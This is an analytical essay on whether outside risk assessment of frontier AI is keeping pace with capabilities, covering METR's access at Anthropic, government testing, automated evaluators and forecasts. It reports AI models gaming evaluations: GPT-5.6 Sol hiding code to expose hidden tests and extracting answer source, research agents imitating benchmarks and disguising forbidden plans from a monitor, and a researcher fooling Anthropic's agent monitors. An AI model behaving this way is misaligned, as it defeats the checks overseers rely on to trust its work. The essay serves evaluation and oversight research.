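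Evaluators face a resource limit when they know a method that would answer the question but lack the money, staff, computing power or access to use it. If no accepted method exists, the limit is scientific. The difference matters for the staged approach because a government can remove many resource limits with a budget or a law, but no one can ensure that researchers will find a new method by a set date.

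### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has over 100 technical staff. Its parent department, DSIT, says in its 2025 to 2026 annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is an average of about one a month since the institute was founded, though it may well test models faster now. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched a model about every two and a half weeks.

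The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. It is doubtful that CAISI has the capacity to make full use of them. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the previous director left in July after three months. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress has to approve the money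 separately.

The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK institute is one of METR's donors. So both official bodies rely partly on the same small group of people. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and policy staff.

METR's most recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, according to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Anthropic signed a deal for computing power worth $10 billion, a thousand times as much, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. The comparison is rough, because the RAND money is only part of METR's income and Anthropic needs computing power to serve its customers as well as for research.

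### Levels of access

What evaluators can find out also depends on how much a developer lets them see.

| Access | What evaluators get | What they can study | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | Abilities on existing tests, resistance to attacks | Unreleased models, and often the model's reasoning |
| Early access | A model days or weeks before launch | The same questions, in time for the release decision | How the company uses the model itself |
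| Internal data and staff | Company records, interviews, sometimes internal systems | Monitoring, the speed of research, models that never reach the public | Whatever the company declines to share |

Some findings require the deepest access and can't be made by testing a company's public product. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes one example, in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, much as they can read a model's written reasoning.

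Anthropic went further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR was getting this access.

More access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several competing companies needs much better security than most organisations of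 its size.

Technology may reduce how much evaluators and AI companies need to trust each other. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Both sides approved the code, and the hardware confirmed that nothing else was running. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then went into a sealed computing environment, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This prevented Google from training its next model on the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

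This could make developers more willing to allow outside tests, and it would keep private benchmarks secret. But the public learned little about Gemini, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no score. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation of how a company works, where evaluators often don't know what to ask for until they have talked to staff.

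### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on several stages of training, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It also told METR when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders cannot learn from public launches.

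According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks itself, and its findings rest on the company's records and what staff told it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company said that it wanted to keep back confidential details that might help its competitors speed up their own work.

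METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep confidential. Readers can see roughly where evidence is missing but cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

The benchmark trend is the easiest part to check. METR published a chart of scores for public and internal models detailed enough for Brinton to estimate the gap between them. Other analysts can fit trend lines to the same scores, but they have to trust Anthropic's figures for the internal models.

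METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR believes AI accounts for most of the speed-up. Readers can only partly check these two claims because both draw partly on redacted evidence. They can check even less about what might slow progress down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

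METR's access still revealed information that the public could not have learned otherwise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The estimate's closeness to two matters because two is also Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

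Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could show other companies how to develop AI faster. His argument deserves some weight because, if he is right, publishing the details would speed up the development that worries METR. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which of the removed details needed protection.

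The study's subject probably made the redactions worse. METR said of its earlier report on rogue deployments at four companies that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about monitoring is sensitive, but rivals would most want evidence about what makes AI research faster. Redaction may therefore be heaviest for the risk from automated AI research, where benchmarks are least adequate and assessors most need internal data.

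Outsiders can check such evidence even if it isn't published. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report. A second evaluator could also read the report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees with METR. Either would cost little compared with repeating the study.

### Working by permission

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which is partly why Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on the company. METR's staff know they could lose their access if they became too troublesome, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, some with close social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it accepts free use of models worth millions of dollars.

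METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it acknowledges that its free use of the companies' models is significant. Donors could remove this dependence by paying for model use at market prices.

METR's record with Anthropic is an encouraging sign that it doesn't soften its criticism. In May METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research, and three months later Anthropic gave it much deeper access. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again.

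But these examples come from a company that chose to invite scrutiny. A developer with more to hide could refuse access or withdraw it after the first critical report. Evaluators will therefore tend to know most about the companies most willing to give them access, and a lack of bad news about the others is poor evidence that they are safe. Larger budgets for evaluators would not change this, but a legal right of access could, although officials would still have to decide which evaluators qualify and how to protect the information they see.

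### Washington's unpublished framework and the auditors

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government tests frontier models. Officials briefed the major AI companies on the finished framework at a closed meeting in August and did not plan to release its details. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, companies can submit a model for a cybersecurity review of up to 30 days before release. That is enough time to run existing tests and perhaps study a few unexpected results, but too short for an 11-week study. The Center also notes that the government had already tried several times to restrict access to frontier models, so a company may not feel entirely free to decline.

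According to Transformer, the framework encourages companies to share a model as close to release as possible, and once they share it, their own employees can no longer use it. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that this could push companies to use earlier, less safe versions internally. Sharing so late would also make the review less useful for studying internal use, which by then has gone on for some time. According to press reports, models whose weights anyone can download were initially exempt, but the White House was planning to include the most capable ones.

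Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the government may have good reason to keep its benchmark secret but none to hide how the programme works. Developers could train models on the benchmark's questions if they were public. Secrecy about the rules has no such benefit, and it prevents outsiders from finding out which models the government must see or what happens after a bad result. Democratic senators have demanded access to the framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, has filed a freedom of information request. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so government testing could expand a good deal without adding much to public knowledge of the risks.

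A separate White House accord, signed in September, commits six companies to hiring outside auditors. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that they agreed in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
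- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may start a month before the companies have standards to audit. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even one that lets the auditor see little and publish nothing. The terms METR got from Anthropic would be a reasonable minimum, because METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers when those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

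Staffing could be difficult too. Repeating METR's 11-week study at all six companies at once would take about 15 full-time people, more than half the technical staff METR names, and would cover only one risk. Accounting firms could supply more people, but most of those people would need training before they could challenge an AI developer's technical claims. The AI companies will also presumably pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing the companies' money.

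### If evaluators had the money and access

There is good evidence that limited resources hold evaluators back. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a model may do better with more computing power. It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A bigger budget would let evaluators come closer to testing what a well-funded attacker could do.

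METR also says that access to internal models and information at four companies let it put an upper limit on the risk of rogue deployments without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It turned donations into staff fairly quickly, hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and making some of its contractors permanent. Governments could multiply evaluators' budgets several times over for a tiny fraction of what developers spend.

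METR's study at Anthropic is also the best evidence against expecting too much from better access. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, even though they had the company's own data and far more money than METR. Better access for outsiders would therefore not have been enough to settle the question.

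A weakness in this reasoning is that a developer may not have tried everything. Part of the apparent scientific limit could be an unwillingness to pay for experiments. Anthropic could, for instance, randomly assign some research teams to use an older model for several months and compare their progress with that of other teams. This would slow the company down, and there might be too few teams for a clear result, but it would probably reveal more than another round of interviews.

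METR was short of hard tasks, and with more money in February it might well have built them sooner. When its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February acknowledged the shortage, METR already knew how to build longer tasks. It hired more staff over the following months, and the new tasks arrived in November.

Money will eventually not be enough, though, because the tasks will take people too long to time. Evaluators would then need another way to grade difficulty, and finding one is a scientific problem rather than a matter of resources.

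Evaluation awareness is much harder to solve with money. The possible approaches METR listed in the same progress report included building highly realistic simulations, though it was unclear whether this would be feasible. METR was also exploring probes, which look for signs in a model's internal activity that it has recognised a test, and monitors, which look for such signs in its written reasoning.

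More resources would help with all of these. Realistic simulations need realistic company data, and probes need access to the model's internals. But researchers can only check whether a probe works on cases where they already know whether the model recognised the test, and a model that behaves differently when tested may not give a reliable account of this. Evaluators could therefore spend a great deal on probes and still not know how often the probes miss. METR's November comparison of alignment and capability tests showed that the problem has been getting worse.

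METR's remaining suggestion is that companies could track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. Companies already have most of the records, so the main obstacles are a shortage of staff and reluctance to share findings. But evaluators would learn about a dangerous tendency only after a model had acted on it.

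## Whether AI can speed up risk assessment

Evaluators are short of skilled labour, and AI models can increasingly supply it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a hopeful case of this kind for alignment research . Human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI systems as good as the best of them could do the same work much faster. For risk assessment, the argument would run like this:

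1. AI speeds up research.
2. Risk assessment is a kind of research.
3. AI speeds up risk assessment at least as much as it speeds up the work of making models more capable.
4. So when AI accelerates its own progress, assessment does not fall further behind.

METR's finding that AI is probably accelerating Anthropic's research supports premise 1, and premise 2 is close to a definition. Premise 3 is the doubtful one, and the formula for how fast models outgrow a test shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI makes capability research a times as fast as now and test-building b times as fast. By the time evaluators finish a test, models have outgrown it by a factor of

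2^((L/D) × (a/b))

If a test takes 12 months to build and AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, capability now grows by a factor of about 10 while the test is being built. If capability research and test-building both become twice as fast, the factor stays at 10. If capability research becomes twice as fast but test-building only 1.5 times as fast, the factor rises to about 22. If capability research becomes twice as fast and test-building three times as fast, it falls to about 5.

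The slowest part of the job limits b, so it matters which parts AI can take over. Suppose AI can do half the work of building a test ten times as fast, and people have to do the other half at their usual speed. A test that used to take a year to build would then take 6.6 months, and speeding up AI's half even more could not bring that below six.

### Work with quick results and work that needs judgement

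When a programmer asks a model to make code run faster, a computer can time the result. The model can try a hundred versions and keep the fastest, and developers can train it on such problems by rewarding the versions that work. Both are much harder when the model has to judge whether a research project deserves a year of someone's time. It may take years to find out, and until then the best measure is the opinion of experts, who take time to consult and often disagree.

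An evaluator's job involves both kinds of work, often within the same task. Part of the job is choosing threat models, which describe who might use an AI system to cause harm or how the system might cause harm by itself.

| Part of the job | What a computer can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing tests | Whether an answer passes | Whether the model cheated, and how to count it if so |
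| Reading transcripts | Whether a quoted passage is really there | What odd behaviour means, and whether the reader missed any |
| Writing tasks | Whether the task runs and the scoring works | Whether success would say anything about danger |
| Choosing threat models | Very little | Which routes to harm are plausible and which matter most |
| Judging a safety argument | Calculations and references | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and what is missing |

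Running tests is the easiest part of risk assessment to automate, but METR (2026) had difficulty even with this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so someone has to choose a rule for counting such attempts even if a computer does the calculation.

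AI already helps assessors read through a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an assessment of GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. People can confirm a case of cheating by reading the flagged passage, but the conclusion about underperformance is harder to confirm because it depends on the AI reviewer having missed nothing important.

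Evaluators can sometimes automate the scoring of tasks that require judgement by collecting people's ratings once and reusing them. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Testing each new model on such a set takes little extra work. However, the test measures agreement with the raters, so it is only as reliable as their judgement, and every new subject requires new ratings.

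### How well models design and judge research

METR's November update contains the most direct test of whether AI can design evaluations, the harder half of an evaluator's job. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

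The improvement over the year is encouraging, but it is hard to project forward because verdicts like "borderline" are not numerical. Evaluators can extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when models will reach a given length of task, but they have no comparable way to estimate when models will write a test that METR wants to use. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

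Judging other people's research plans is closer to reviewing a safety case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which AI safety research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who was highly confident in the scores rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

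Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60% too. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it used more computing power on each answer, which suggests some real skill, but the evidence is weak.

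Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the shortfall may be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, although the researchers had told them not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. An assessor who knows about these problems could correct for both.

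The human figure is also somewhat doubtful. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals by themselves, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That seems right, so the test is weak evidence of how either would do with a week to study one proposal. But the low agreement is also a problem for training models to judge research, since the natural training data are experts' opinions.

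*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to do, so it doesn't rely only on opinion. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, those that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were generally not good ideas that people had overlooked.

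The same experts found that AI proposals trailed human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. An expert evaluator can quickly reject a badly written plan, but may need an afternoon to see that the test proposed in a well-written one would not work. If models produce many such plans, they could add to the work of the evaluators they are meant to help.

### Why AI did better at fixing known failures

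AI agents have done much better on another part of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and following harmful instructions hidden in data.

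For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, received a score and tried again, with access to the others' results. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

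The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, so the scoring favored methods that improved on all the benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. These methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

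Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a result and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which gives them an advantage. The result still shows how useful cheap feedback is. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a hundred hours of failed attempts by an agent would cost less than three hours of the researcher's time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, likewise found that agents outperformed people on the well-specified problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

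These successes are consistent with the poor results at METR and on TASTE because the models were given different work. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules, and the agents then searched for methods that scored well. METR asked models to do the part that Chen and colleagues had done themselves. In TASTE, models had to judge proposals without running any experiments. Current models can evidently make a great deal of progress towards a goal that somebody has already turned into a score, but they are much worse at deciding what to score.

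Chen and colleagues also studied how to fix models. Fixing a model can make it harder for assessors to find out how dangerous it is. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a high score on that benchmark was no longer good evidence about the model's behaviour. If developers automate this kind of repair, assessors will need more tests that no agent has optimised against, and models are bad at the hard part of making those tests.

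Developers may still be able to use an existing model to repair a stronger one. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% for alignment in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This would help if the stronger model would otherwise go unrepaired. Like the main experiment, this one covered only the ten failures, and a dangerous tendency that the audits did not look for could have survived or got worse.

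Chen and colleagues expect alignment work to lag behind capability work for a similar reason. New or very rare failures have no benchmark for agents to optimise. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days. If each test took three days and five ran at once, 150 attempts would take three months instead of two days. Assessors who want to observe such behaviour face the same wait, even if an AI researcher works faster.

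### Capability research needs judgement too

A fair objection is that the same problems should also slow capability research. IdeaTaste tested models in ordinary research fields, and they were bad at choosing approaches there. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that market pressure will push companies to make AI good at conceptual work, because normal science needs it. On this view, assessors only need to wait for the improvement that companies are paying for anyway.

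The pressure is real, and METR's year-on-year improvement may be an early result of it. But mediocre judgement combined with a lot of computing power is more useful to a developer than to an assessor. A capability researcher who picks ten bad ideas and one good one can run eleven experiments and keep whichever ideas improve the model. An assessor who picks the wrong threat model gets a reassuring result, and nothing in that result shows that the real danger was elsewhere. Premise 3 could become true if models' judgement gets good enough that assessors no longer need the feedback they lack, but the present evidence suggests that it is false now for the parts of risk assessment that depend on judgement.

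### Checking the AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades the work of other models. Evaluators need AI judges to automate scoring that a simple program can't do. Every judge makes mistakes, so evaluators also have to measure how often. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter, describes growing evidence that what looks like a limit on models' abilities can be an error by the judge.

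Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts of its agents at work, and the agents seriously misbehave in 100 of them. An AI judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 1,089 in all, 90 of them correctly. This reduces the number of transcripts to read by about 99%, leaving few enough for a few people to read.

It is hard to confirm that the judge catches 90%. The ten bad transcripts it missed are somewhere among the 98,911 it passed. If people read 1,000 of those at random, they will most likely find no bad ones, but they would probably also find none if the judge had missed 50. Measuring the miss rate directly would require much of the reading the judge was supposed to save.

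Chen and colleagues had this problem with their own agents. Their monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a higher score by chance, but in some it built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. The agents that cheated ran on Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that one copy of the model recognised in another, and the true figure could be higher.

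Using more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement looks like strong confirmation. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of error dangerous even when no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The research could look compelling and still contain critical mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that AI agents' uncertainties are correlated because the agents share weights, training processes and data. Treating the agents' findings as independent would make a safety conclusion look firmer than it is, even if no single piece of evidence was wrong.

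One reply is to test judges on cases with known answers. Evaluators can plant misbehaviour in transcripts, or a fatal flaw in an otherwise sound safety argument, and count how many of these problems the judge finds. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers for a huge amount of this work, since testing an evaluation method is itself an experiment with a result. For judging research plans, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with conference reviewers' scores, far more than the 92 pairs in TASTE. Running such tests is probably the best use of AI in assessment at the moment, because it uses experiments, which models are good at, to improve evaluation, where they are weak. But a judge that finds every planted flaw may still miss the kinds no one has thought of, which are the errors that worry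 Bowkis and colleagues.

Evaluators can also use methods that require less trust in the judge. The newsletter describes one from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, for problems too hard for people to check in full. An answer passes unless someone can point to a specific mistake that others can verify. An AI critic doesn't need to be trustworthy in this role, because people check each mistake it reports. The method helps reviewers reject bad safety cases more than approve good ones, because even if ten AI critics find no flaw, they may all have the same blind spot.

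Human reviewers also have blind spots, and they are slow and few. The researchers in TASTE barely agreed with one another before they talked. An AI judge with a known weakness can still be better than a tired expert with six minutes. It can be far better than no reader at all, which is the realistic alternative for most of a company's transcripts. An AI judge compares less favourably where an evaluator would otherwise have assigned a few good people for several weeks, as METR did at Anthropic.

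People also have to understand what the AI has done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by making every agent write a short paper about its method before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. But the agents produced 1,601 methods, and at ten minutes a paper, one person would need almost seven working weeks to read them all.

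## Forecasts that the gap will narrow or widen

Many people forecast how capable AI will be in a few years, but very few forecast how good risk assessment will be, and even fewer compare the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, predicts capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR has made forecasts about both capabilities and risk assessment. In early 2026, Lawrence Chan, also of METR but writing in a personal capacity, made a forecast about the gap itself. He thought it likely that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

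For most other purposes, a forecast of the gap has to combine somebody's forecast of capabilities with a guess about assessment.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's study inside Anthropic is the best evidence that capabilities are improving faster than before. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, is that progress is about twice as fast, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

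Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. An evaluator covering the whole industry should probably plan for the lower figure at most companies but be ready for the higher one at Anthropic.

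METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. A speed-up caused by AI could feed on itself, since better models would do more of the research on their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally,

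research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her rough estimate to ten because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

If AI gives researchers that much help and each new model gives more, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. If that help levelled off, progress would gradually slow again. Cotra did not work on the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

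nostalgebraist read the same trend sceptically in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company has had one such jump, so Anthropic's may be the same change arriving later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 jump, because they were not yet good enough.

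This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does. METR had internal evidence for crediting AI, but outsiders can't check it. If nostalgebraist is right, there is less reason to expect further acceleration. The gap could still widen without acceleration if capabilities keep improving faster than assessment does.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest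 a slowdown instead.

Part of the fast decline could be OpenAI making up for lost time. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the chart would bend sharply without any help from AI, and the fast decline would end when the backlog ran out. The data seem consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small.

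Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect that loss. This year the measures diverged in the other direction. The loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output.

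The loss data suggest that pretraining, which had contributed little at OpenAI for years, is again improving models. They do not show that dangerous abilities are growing seven times as fast.

### How forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed considerably in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without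 AI.

METR's report on Anthropic then persuaded all the forecasters that such a system will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a good deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They take METR's estimates to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

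These forecasts deserve some weight, but they depend heavily on one report that lacks important evidence. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Other models give later dates. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simpler version of the AI Futures model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's list of research notes.

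Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reasonable arguments that models might by then have a time horizon of eight hours, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

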